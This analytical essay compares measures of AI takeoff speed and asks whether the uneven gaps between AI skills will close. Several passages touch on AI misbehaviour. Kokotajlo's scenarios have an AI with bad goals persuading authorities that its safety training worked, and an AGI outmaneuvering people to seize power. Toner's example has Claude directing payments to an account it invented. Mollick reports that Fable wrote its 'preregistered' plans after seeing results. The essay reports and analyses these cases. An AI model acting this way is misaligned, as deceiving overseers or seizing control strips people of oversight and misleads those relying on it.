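With the set of tasks AI does held fixed, its share is 90 percent when it costs as much as people, 47 percent when it costs a hundredth as much, and 8 percent when it costs a ten-thousandth as much. At that last price, the share has fallen back below Baumann's start line, so it can cross that line more than once, and it may never reach 90 percent.

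AI would have to do about 98.9 percent of tasks to hold a 90 percent share at a hundredth of the human cost, and 99.9 percent at a ten-thousandth. When AI is this cheap, the end line requires it to do nearly all tasks, rather than nine-tenths of them.

The result depends on the elasticity, and economists write this in more than one way. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the usual conversion, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity and $\rho$ is a parameter that is negative when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Tom Davidson, who modeled takeoff for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used a $\rho$ of −0.5, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. That makes the elasticity about 0.67. AI's share of spending, still with 90 percent of the tasks, would be:

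| AI's cost relative to people | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.67 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A hundredth | 47% | 66% | 90% | 99.9% |
| A ten-thousandth | 8% | 29% | 90% | Over 99.99% |

If the elasticity is above 1, the problem disappears, because buyers buy so much more of the cheaper work that they spend more on it in total. Even below 1, one could object that AI wouldn't stay at 90 percent of tasks. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automation keeps spreading to new tasks, and this outweighs the fall in spending on the old ones, so the share of income that goes to machines and other capital rises. That is plausible if automation reaches new tasks steadily, but less so if one group of tasks stays unautomated for years.

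### The share measure with five skills

The five invented skills from earlier, which reached human level in years 0, 3, 10, 14 and 22, can serve as a test of this kind. Suppose each skill supplies a fifth of the economy's tasks and the elasticity is 0.5. AI takes over each skill in the year it reaches human level at that skill, at the same cost as a person, and the cost then halves every year.

| Year | Skill AI takes over | AI's share just before | AI's share just after |
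|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | B | 8% | 31% |
| 10 | C | 4% | 36% |
| 14 | D | 12% | 56% |
| 22 | E | 7% | 100% |

AI's share of the money rises through 10 percent four times, in years 0, 3, 10 and 22, and reaches 90 percent only in year 22. The takeoff lasts 22, 19, 12 or zero years, depending on which crossing counts as the start. Just before AI takes over skill E, it does four-fifths of all tasks and gets 7 percent of the money. Using only five large blocks of tasks exaggerates the jumps, and the share would change more smoothly in a real economy with thousands of tasks. But it would still fall whenever AI got cheaper faster than it took over new work.

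### Christiano's doublings

Paul Christiano's 2018 test uses only total world output, not AI's share of it. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles within a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If output doubles in a single year without such a four-year interval beforehand, the takeoff is fast. Output might also never double in a year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls the belief that growth will never get very high, perhaps meaning above 30 percent a year, "no takeoff".

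Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history, because doubling world output in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the highest rate the world economy has sustained.

A reply to the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, illustrates the border between slow and fast takeoff with a simple example. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is also 1, since the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was about 0.01, so the total grew from 1.01 to 2. That is almost a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would complete it, so the takeoff is just barely slow.

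If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces half as much as people. Total output has risen by only about 50 percent over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. The border between slow and fast takeoff is therefore roughly a tripling of AI output each year.

The respondent raises the estimated chance of a fast takeoff by this test from 30 percent to 40 or 50, with most of that probability in worlds close to the border between fast and slow. The respondent also argues that takeoff could be slow because people and AI complement each other. If AI is good at short tasks and people at long ones, they produce more together than they would separately, and AI affects output earlier. The respondent sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that this effect is enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Another participant in the discussion thinks complementarity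 is too small to matter, and says their disagreement depends on this point.

Measuring total output instead of human level removes the need to choose a standard for each skill, but someone still has to decide how much each skill counts. The reply concedes that a takeoff could well be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending mostly on how much AI research is worth compared with other mental work.

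The five skills pass Christiano's test cleanly. Keep the same assumptions, treat cost as the resources a task uses, and hold the economy's total resources fixed. Output then grows as follows:

| Year | Skill AI takes over | Growth in the year before | Growth in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0% | 13% |
| 3 | B | 7% | 21% |
| 10 | C | 3% | 25% |
| 14 | D | 10% | 43% |
| 22 | E | 6% | 100% |

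A four-year doubling of output is complete by year 15 and the first one-year doubling starts in year 22, so this is a slow takeoff. Output rises about 21-fold between year 0 and year 22, or 88 years of economic time. But in the year before AI passes human level at the last skill, growth is only 6 percent, down from 43 percent seven years earlier. A finance ministry that watched only output would probably have decided in year 21 that the boom had ended.

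### Why the remaining tasks hold back output

Growth fades between takeovers because the tasks AI can't do limit output. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, the same average that let a weak skill pull down the combined score. Suppose AI does unlimited amounts of 90 percent of tasks for free. The harmonic mean is then ten times the amount of each remaining task. If all the displaced workers move into those tasks, ten times as many people do them, and output is 100 times what it was. If they stop working instead, output is only 10 times what it was.

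| Share of tasks AI does for nothing | Ceiling on output if displaced workers move | Ceiling if they stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times |

*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, represents these two extremes in much more detail. One part turns investment into computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. Another converts that computing power into the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" to do them. The last part calculates output, some of which people reinvest in AI. Users can set how strongly tasks depend on one another, and the model includes other constraints that slow growth, such as the cost of building factories quickly and limits on energy.

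Epoch AI says GATE treats tasks simply. The list of tasks never changes, one rule sets the order in which AI learns them, and the model doesn't distinguish manual from mental work. It can therefore show what happens to output while AI still can't do some tasks, but it can't forecast that those will be manual tasks like opening jars.

Economists who study the bottleneck expect it to be severe. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that in key sectors of the US economy, machine productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. The tasks left to people then limit everything else. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites two figures from the paper: output 4 percent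 higher by 2040 because of AI, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

Those figures depend heavily on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13 percent a year by 2040, and expects at least 30 percent by then because automation will come earlier than they allow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, provided automation moves fast enough. So the economists and the AI optimists largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about when the last skills will arrive.

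### From 20 percent of tasks to all of them

Davidson's measure is more closely tied to capability. It is the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100 percent, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to reorganize their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run a copy for every person the AI would replace.

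Using 2020 weights avoids the problem with Baumann's share, because a task worth 1 percent of the 2020 economy always counts for 1 percent, however cheap AI makes it. But the measure leaves out new kinds of work, as Davidson acknowledges.

Davidson calls the 20 percent start line fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars could be enough to cross a 5 percent line, and by 50 percent AI might already be transforming the world. At 20 percent, AI could add around $10 trillion a year to world output, which is a fifth of the roughly $50 trillion that people earn out of the world's $100 trillion. In early 2023, when Astral Codex Ten says the report came out, Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1 percent.

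His median estimate is three years. He got there in stages:

1. He guessed that AI for 100 percent of tasks needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI for 20 percent. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.)
2. If growing investment alone drives progress, effective compute rises about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold rise takes eight years.
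3. AI also helps to improve AI. With that included, along with some extra bottlenecks, his best guess fell to about five years.
4. When he ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, the median came out at about three.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives his personal odds, and warns that they are not robust. He also timed the same step for AI research alone:

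| Length of the step from 20% to 100% | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | About 10% | Not given |
| Under 1 year | About 25% | About 10% |
| Under 3 years | About 50% | About 30% |
| Under 10 years | About 80% | About 70% |

The step looks slower in AI research than across all cognitive tasks, although he expects AI to automate research sooner than the rest of the economy. This is because the measurement for research starts earlier, when AI is helping less with research. By the time AI can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, it will probably already be doing more than a fifth of AI research.

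Davidson's interval ends when AI can do "all tasks". This is the weakest-skill rule again, with "AI at the level of a human professional" marking the end of the takeoff. Bostrom's takeoff starts at about that point, and Davidson thinks reaching superintelligence from there would take less than a year. In the five-skill example, if all the skills are cognitive, Davidson's measure runs from year 0 to year 22, while a weakest-skill version of Bostrom's runs from year 22 to year 26. The length of Davidson's takeoff depends almost entirely on how far apart the dates are when different skills reach human level, which Bostrom's measure leaves out. Davidson's is therefore a better guide to how long the world would have partly capable AI, provided someone can tell when AI can do the last task.

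Davidson puts about 40 percent on a takeoff of more than five years, mainly because AI may be far better suited to some tasks than others. People have arguably automated more than 80 percent of the mental work done in 1700, most of it on farms, without coming close to automating the rest. AI might likewise automate an easy fifth of today's tasks without being close to automating the others. He also concedes that much of his evidence for a short step, such as the comparison between the brains of chimpanzees and humans, treats intelligence as a single quantity. His model does the same when it ranks every AI by effective compute.

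He leaves out manual labor but counts the thinking it involves, such as a plumber's judgment on a job. He admits that the percentage of tasks AI can do will be hard to measure. No statistics office publishes the figure, so in practice the start of his interval would be a matter of opinion.

Use would lag behind capability. If people align the AI, Davidson expects its deployment to take about ten years to grow from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent, because firms adapt slowly, workers resist and people are wary of handing over decisions. So Baumann's share would probably give a longer takeoff than Davidson's capability measure for the same AI.

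### Does output move too late?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that output is the wrong thing to watch and that the "point of no return", the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, matters instead. AI's abilities cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but different abilities may cause each, with different delays, so he sees no reason to expect them to arrive together.

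Kokotajlo's scenarios for an early point of no return mostly involve an AI that is strong in a few skills. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace many workers, but it might be worth the money as an adviser to a political faction. A government could keep its best AI for military use and off the market. An AI with bad goals might need only to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid. That seems much easier than speeding up the world economy, which requires new factories and products. Kokotajlo grants that the point of no return might instead coincide with faster growth or come years after it.

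He offers a historical parallel. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output apparently still followed its old trend. Growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. People conquered by Europeans would have learned little about their situation from figures on world output.

A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Even at the earlier rate, a population would have grown about 4,000-fold over the 6,000 years before 1000 AD, while standard estimates for that period are more like 50-fold. Kokotajlo answered that an observer at the time could still have dismissed the early growth as recovery and noise, but he accepted that the Industrial Revolution supports his case less than he had thought. The commenter's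 reply is a good one, though it uses population when the argument was about output, and it relies on guesses about the distant past.

Kokotajlo uses a hypothetical AGI to show that Christiano's test can give the wrong answer. The AGI costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking. It is worse than people at handling objects but better at science and at predicting what people will do. It passes the point of no return quickly because it can outmaneuver its opponents. But at that price it hardly affects the economy, and later bottlenecks slow its effect further, so world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. By Christiano's test, this takeoff would be slow, although people had almost no time to respond. The test fails here because the AI's skills are uneven and include those that matter for power but not those that matter for output.

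The strength of the objection depends on how likely such a profile is. Davidson thinks there is only about a 15 percent chance that some AI could disempower humanity before AI adds $3 trillion a year to the economy, though he calls that estimate especially shaky. Adding $3 trillion takes only about 6 percent of cognitive tasks by value, and he expects AI to be capable of more than 60 percent before it could disempower humanity. People are also trying hard to make AI useful and trying to prevent it from taking over. His main worry is the delay between capability and deployment, and he answers that part of Kokotajlo's argument least well.

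Jones (2026), an economist who expects slow growth, gives Kokotajlo some support. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* argues that growth won't accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, but that the same weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner. A chain works only if every link holds, so an attacker needs to break just one. For example, an AI that is superhuman at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it could run a bank.

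Kokotajlo proposes judging takeoff speed not by world output but by five conditions in the period before the point of no return. A takeoff is slower to the extent that smaller failures give warning, the AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried, several projects are near the front, and the world has already become strange. He admits that the list has no precise criteria and, in the comments, that it is probably incomplete. It describes what people want a slow takeoff to provide, but nobody could use it to date a takeoff. He thinks the share prices of AI companies are a better gauge than world output, though not a great one.

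### Progress in physical technology

Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence proposes a measure between capability and output. It starts with the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved things like batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the last 20 years or so. The measure is the number of years of progress at that pace that each calendar year would bring once AI could do all the intellectual work in those fields.

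This quantifies the dispute between skeptics who expect a modest speedup and people who expect a takeoff. It also separates two views of how a takeoff would happen. On the fast view, physical technology hardly changes for some months while AI improves itself in software, and then advances rapidly. On the slow view, AI must also automate the making of chips, power and robots before the feedback loop speeds up, so the change takes years and people outside the AI companies can see it coming.

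The pace of technological progress is a rate, so measuring it requires no end date. It has the same weighting problem as other averages, since AI might speed up progress in materials tenfold and in spacecraft not at all. It could also stay flat through a dangerous period, because an AI can break into computer networks without advances in technologies such as batteries.

### Intervals, rates and what they miss

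Only Baumann's and Davidson's measures still time the interval between two thresholds, and both define those thresholds by how much of the economy or its work AI can take over. Christiano's test compares two speeds of growth to classify a takeoff as slow or fast, but it doesn't give the takeoff's length. The other measures are rates or descriptions.

| Measure | Kind | Result for the five invented skills | What could happen without affecting it |
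|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann's 10% to 90% of economic activity | Interval | 22, 19, 12 or 0 years | AI takes over more work while getting so cheap that its share falls |
| Davidson's 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Interval | 22 years | Anything after the last cognitive task, and all progress in handwork |
| Christiano's doublings of world output | Order of two growth rates | Slow | A loss of political or military control to an AI that adds little to output |
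| Years of physical-technology progress per year | Rate | Not defined, since the example has no scientific fields | A takeoff confined to software |
| Epoch AI's capability index | Rate | Not defined, since the example has no benchmarks | A few missing skills that keep AI from working alone |
| Kokotajlo's five conditions | Description | Not defined | Speed itself, if the warnings and the worry are there |

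Rates are easier to use than intervals while a takeoff is under way, because an observer can notice growth going from 3 percent to 10 percent without knowing when the rise began or will end. But a government can't use rates to work out how many years it has left. It could use an interval for that, but only if AI's abilities keep rising toward the end line, and in the five-skill example AI took over the last fifth of the work eight years after it took over the fourth fifth.

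## Will the gaps between skills close?

When a takeoff is timed from the skills that AI still lacks, the choice of counting rule will hardly matter if those skills arrive close together compared with the length of the takeoff. If they arrive far apart, the time from human level to superintelligence will stay ambiguous.

Faster progress alone wouldn't resolve the disagreement over how long a takeoff lasts. Suppose one skill trails another by 30 points on some scale, the step from human level to far beyond the best people is also 30 points, and both skills gain 15 points a year. The weaker skill reaches human level two years after the stronger one, on the day the stronger one becomes superhuman. Depending on the counting rule, the takeoff lasts 4, 2 or 0 years. If both skills gain 60 points a year, the answers are 12, 6 or 0 months. The takeoff is four times as fast, but the answers differ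 by just as much relative to its length. That relative difference shrinks only if the weaker skill gains on the stronger one.

### Four reasons the gaps may last

The best-known argument that the gaps will last is *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk by Helen Toner, who leads a policy research center at Georgetown University. It describes models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. When Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, Claude set prices and took orders, but it also turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15 and told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

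Most people she talks to expect this unevenness to fade. She gives four reasons it might not, all of which have more to do with the tasks than with any particular model.

Some skills lag because the work is hard to check. Developers can now make a model very good at any task for which they have a reliable signal of success, so models have improved faster at mathematics and code. Nobody has such a signal for business strategy, which may take years to prove right or wrong, or for arranging a summer of camps for several children with different friends.

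Some of what a worker needs to know can't be put in a prompt. A programmer can paste in a codebase because it is text, but one of Toner's colleagues manages their center's finances through several awkward university portals, with partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to call when something doesn't work. An AI built to do this work at Georgetown would probably have to be rebuilt for another university.

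An army has opponents who try to make its AI fail, and so does any business whose AI reads the open web, but a scientist who uses AI in the lab does not.

The last reason is physical work, which matters more to desk jobs than it seems to. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds and rebuilds his own equipment. An older colleague could advise him over a video call, so the advice would count as a "cognitive" task by the usual definition. Toner has a hard time imagining an AI giving that advice well without decades of tinkering behind it.

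The evidence is strongest for the point about context. In OpenAI's GDPval test, expert graders compare work by AI and by professionals from 44 occupations without knowing which is which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported in October 2025 that models did well when the brief contained everything they needed. They appeared to do worse in occupations that depend on slowly built relationships or on guessing what a client really wants. By March 2026 the latest models matched or beat the professionals 82 percent of the time, according to *The Shape of the Thing*, a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor who helped to coin the term "jagged frontier". That is a big gain in work where the brief is complete, but it is little evidence of progress in work that depends on missing context.

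The point about opponents may be the most durable, though Toner doesn't put it this way. Attackers get better AI too, so the standard defenders must meet keeps rising.

Toner says none of this implies slow progress. AI could still surpass people at most or all things in the long run, and it could be very disruptive soon, because people will use its strongest skills intensively while the others lag. She doubts forecasts that extend a trend to its end and ignore the order in which abilities arrive. In a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she adds that lasting gaps make a fast takeoff less likely, such as one in which an automated researcher makes ten years of progress in six months. That follows only if AI research needs one of the lagging skills. Her best guess is that the gaps will last, though she isn't certain.

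### Straight lines on a graph

Toner's clearest example of the opposite view is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It shows the growth of computing power, with a right-hand scale that matches GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. The line continues to an automated AI researcher. Toner calls this her least favorite vertical axis, because it assumes that AI will climb through human levels the way a child does.

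Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, finds it "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He says this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He adds together the gains from more computing power, better algorithms and "unhobbling", which means removing handicaps, for example by giving a model tools or room to reason. A decade earlier, models could barely identify pictures of cats and dogs, and people who correctly expected the trend to continue were mocked.

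Others also judge progress by a single trend line. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says he feels vertigo when he looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that AI will probably improve much faster than people expect.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up better than most, since some forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But the forecast extrapolates an average, which doesn't show how much individual skills differ, so its success so far is weak evidence that the gaps between skills will close.

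His next step is a better argument for closing them. Once AI can do AI research, he expects developers to run as many as 100 million human-equivalent researchers, and whatever AI is still bad at becomes one more research problem. Alex Albert of Anthropic puts the attitude in a line that Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes: "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". (The "bitter lesson" is the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that experts design for one problem.)

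Toner grants that these people might be right. But research on a skill needs some way to tell whether the skill has improved. A hundred million researchers working on event planning would still need to know which of two plans was better, and when models designed tests for METR's staff, the staff found them useless. The researchers could ask people to rate the plans, but that would be slow. Physical skills need robots and practice, which also take time. So automated research would probably close some gaps much faster than others, at least at first.

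Another version of the view concerns "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a human remote worker does, so an employer could hire one without changing anything else. The Remote Labor Index tests something close to this. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the results. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, as the journalist Rachyl Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

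That is a sixfold rise, though some of it may come from better scaffolding around the models. The models still fail to complete about 84 percent of projects, and freelance work is an easy case because the client writes the brief and the freelancer never has to learn how the client's office works. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, told Jones that he expects people and AI together to do better than either alone for a while, but that "as with chess it will eventually be more efficient to use AIs alone".

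### How many dimensions does intelligence have?

Behind this dispute is an older one about how many dimensions intelligence has, which Robin Hanson discusses in a November 2026 post on Overcoming Bias. If intelligence has few dimensions, an AI that becomes superintelligent in a few key areas has learned how to learn and will pick up most other tasks easily. If it has many, developers must work hard on each area separately. Hanson says he has known the question since 1984 and that it was one of his main disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI.

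Hanson approaches the question by asking why some people are smarter than others. They might have a few better general abilities that help them learn everything faster. Or they might have better brain hardware, which lets them apply the large stock of methods that all humans inherit more quickly and reliably. Hanson thinks the hardware explanation is more likely. On that view, becoming brilliant at mathematics and code doesn't give an AI the rest of those methods, so he forecasts that AI will need decades to spread.

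Even if AI has to improve along many dimensions, closing the gaps might not take decades. If a hundred skills each need two years of separate work, one team needs two centuries, but a hundred teams need two years. On Hanson's view, closing the gaps takes a lot of work, but it is slow only if the work can't be done in parallel. A company with automated researchers would have plenty of teams, but it might run short of data or of people able to judge the results, which is the problem Toner raises.

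Like Toner, Hanson attributes the fast progress in mathematics and coding to easy checking, but he notes that AI is also very good at essays, which a computer can't mark. He thinks this is because language models learned from huge collections of human writing. So a skill can advance without reliable checking if people have left enough examples of it. People have written millions of essays but very little about dealing with a difficult supplier.

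He says that physics simulations have so far brought only limited gains in physical skills. In the same month, though, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says the model has improved even at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. It beat most systems built specially for robots.

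If general ability produced that jump, it is a serious problem for Hanson's view. But GPT-6 Astra scored only 29.8 percent on RoboDojo, though it came close to Fable 5.2 on a coding test (65.5 percent against 69.9). So two models with similar coding skill can differ by a factor of two with robots, as one would expect if the skills were separate. A company can also truthfully say that it never trained a model on a particular task when it has trained it on many similar ones. Whichever side is right about dimensions, the jump does weaken the idea that physical skills must lag for decades, although a simulated arm is easier to control than a real one.

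Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, doubts that anyone can predict which human skill AI will match last. AI has steadily caught up in recognizing faces, producing language and reasoning about what others think, although a common explanation of the gaps is that evolution gave people a head start in skills like these, which their ancestors needed. Coey sees no reason why scientific taste should be different. He imagines an AI that could reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what physicists knew in 1904 but still lose to the best human at selling business software.

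### One user's trials of Fable 5.2

Mollick tried Fable 5.2 before its launch and wrote on his blog, One Useful Thing, in November 2026 that it was "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and most whole jobs.

He asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. It had no public instructions, so it worked out how to control the keys from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

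Mollick also asked Fable for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments for the first issues. Mollick, who grades business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this one from a team of his MBA students. Fable put the chance of success at 20 to 40 percent. Mollick stopped before the launch, so the trial doesn't show whether Fable could run the business, and he suspects it would have needed a few hours of human help a week.

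The other trials turned up clearer faults. Fable rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and Mollick checked it and found no major errors. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable also explained why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering what Auden had said about it. Fable noticed none of these faults itself, though each took only minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out.

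Fable chose the question, found the data and wrote the analysis for a research paper. It estimated that company registrations rose about 17 percent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students, but it ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to register its methods publicly in advance, but it kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

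These gaps differ from the ones Mollick described before. In April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, he already called the best models "Jagged AGI", but the problem then was unreliability, and it often took an expert to tell where AI worked. He now says that the jaggedness lies in taste, judgment, and keeping many moving parts going, and no longer in simple errors or made-up facts. His earlier post, *The twilight of the chatbots*, argued that such qualities are hard to benchmark and matter more as tasks get longer.

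This evidence comes from one user. Mollick chose the tasks, graded most of them himself, and admits that he can't always tell bad taste from a vague request. He also had early access to an expensive model. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstrations convincing but couldn't afford to repeat them. Still, the faults are specific enough for others to look for, and they suggest that AI has closed the easier gaps and left harder ones.

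Gaps can also reopen. In November, Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought models had overcome.

### Measuring the gap from one model to the next

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct of a few studies that have tracked several generations of models on the same tests. The researchers first gave models from 2024 parts of a standard adult intelligence test. Most scored around the 99th percentile of people on verbal comprehension and working memory, and below the 1st on visual reasoning. Because the interesting differences between models lie beyond the range of people's scores, the researchers built nine harder tests and gave them to six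 Gemini models in order of release.

The percentages of correct answers below come from their results, and the gap is the difference between them. One algebra test describes balanced scales in words, and the other shows equivalent problems in pictures.

| Gemini model | Best of nine tests | Worst of nine tests | Gap in points | Algebra in words | Algebra in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 96 | 29 | 67 | 46 | 31 |
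| 1.5 Pro | 97 | 28 | 69 | 62 | 28 |
| 2.5 Flash | 98 | 53 | 45 | 87 | 69 |
| 2.5 Pro | 100 | 62 | 38 | 90 | 69 |
| 3.0 Flash | 100 | 69 | 31 | 95 | 92 |
| 3.1 Pro | 100 | 80 | 20 | 97 | 97 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models are developing unevenly and that making them bigger may not be enough to fix this. But their results seem to favor the view that the gaps will close. The gap between the best and worst test scores shrank by more than two-thirds. Scores on algebra problems shown in pictures fell far behind scores on algebra problems in words, then caught up completely.

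Part of the narrowing comes from the scoring, because no score can pass 100 percent and weak skills can catch up while strong ones have little left to gain. Counting right answers for each wrong one avoids some of this. On vocabulary, the first model gave 22 right answers for each wrong one and the last gave 183. On spotting what is missing from a picture, the figure rose from 1.1 to 3.9. By this measure, vocabulary's lead grew from about 19-fold to 47-fold, while in percentage points it fell from 43 to 20. The 47-fold figure is unreliable, since the last model made only one vocabulary mistake and a second would have halved it. But whether the gap grows or shrinks clearly depends on the scale, and the researchers say that scores on their tests are nearing the maximum. They also didn't give the harder tests to people, so the results can't show when each skill reached human level.

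Coey believes the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps improving while every model still makes basic mistakes somewhere. He gives no measurements. If "worst" means the worst task anyone can find, he is probably right, since people keep finding new tasks that AI does badly. The Gemini study used a fixed set of nine tests, and timing a takeoff also requires a fixed list.

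In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's answers on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. AI improved broadly across these tasks, with little sign of sudden gains confined to narrow groups. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, its success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, by 2030 models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 percent of the time.

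The study's finding supports people who expect AI to reach human level in the remaining desk skills at about the same time. But if every skill improves by the same amount, the gaps between them remain. The study also covers only text tasks that a language model could attempt, which excludes most of what Toner worries about.

AI's ability to do whole jobs may catch up suddenly with its ability to do the parts. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 615 business questions. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, the average score with partial credit rose from 64 to 87 percent, and the share of fully complete answers rose from 13 to 48 percent. Those shares are about what we would expect if each question had five parts and the model got each part right independently, since 0.64 to the fifth power is 0.11 and 0.87 to the fifth power is 0.50. At 98 percent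 per part, 90 percent of answers would be complete. So a model that rarely finishes a task correctly can become good at it after a modest further gain on the parts.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are random. A test by Toloka, reported in *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, suggests that many aren't. When two models from different laboratories failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 30 percent. Toloka sells services to AI developers, and its tasks all concerned company policies, so the figure may not generalize. If it does, some gaps come from something the laboratories do in common, and combining several models won't close them.

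More computing power doesn't reliably close the gaps between skills. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models did worse on certain benchmarks, and other work in which accuracy fell when models took more reasoning steps.

### What would favor each side

A large gain in a skill that nobody had trained for would be the most informative observation. The RoboDojo jump would be strong evidence for the few-dimensions view if Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5.2 had received almost no robot training. Similar jumps with as little training in models from several companies would be stronger evidence. If each lagging skill improves only after a company buys data for it, Hanson's picture is closer to the truth.

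Anthropic's recent acceleration also provides a test of whether automated research fills gaps between skills. METR measured the acceleration mostly on tasks that a computer can mark. If automated research fills the gaps, the speedup should also appear within a year or two in skills that computers can't mark, such as planning an event or deciding what to cut from a paper. If coding keeps accelerating while those skills improve at their old pace, Toner's first reason still holds.

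The Remote Labor Index is a fair measure of self-contained work, and a score near 90 percent would show that AI can do freelance projects. A better test of a drop-in worker is whether it succeeds in an office whose habits nobody has written down. A trial that placed the same agent in several firms, with no special preparation for any of them, would directly test Toner's point about context.

The faults Mollick describes could also be measured. Several users could give each new model the same open-ended jobs, without knowing which model they were using, and count the problems they had to point out because the model missed them. If that count falls to the level of a good human colleague within a few generations, the gap in judgment is closing like any other.
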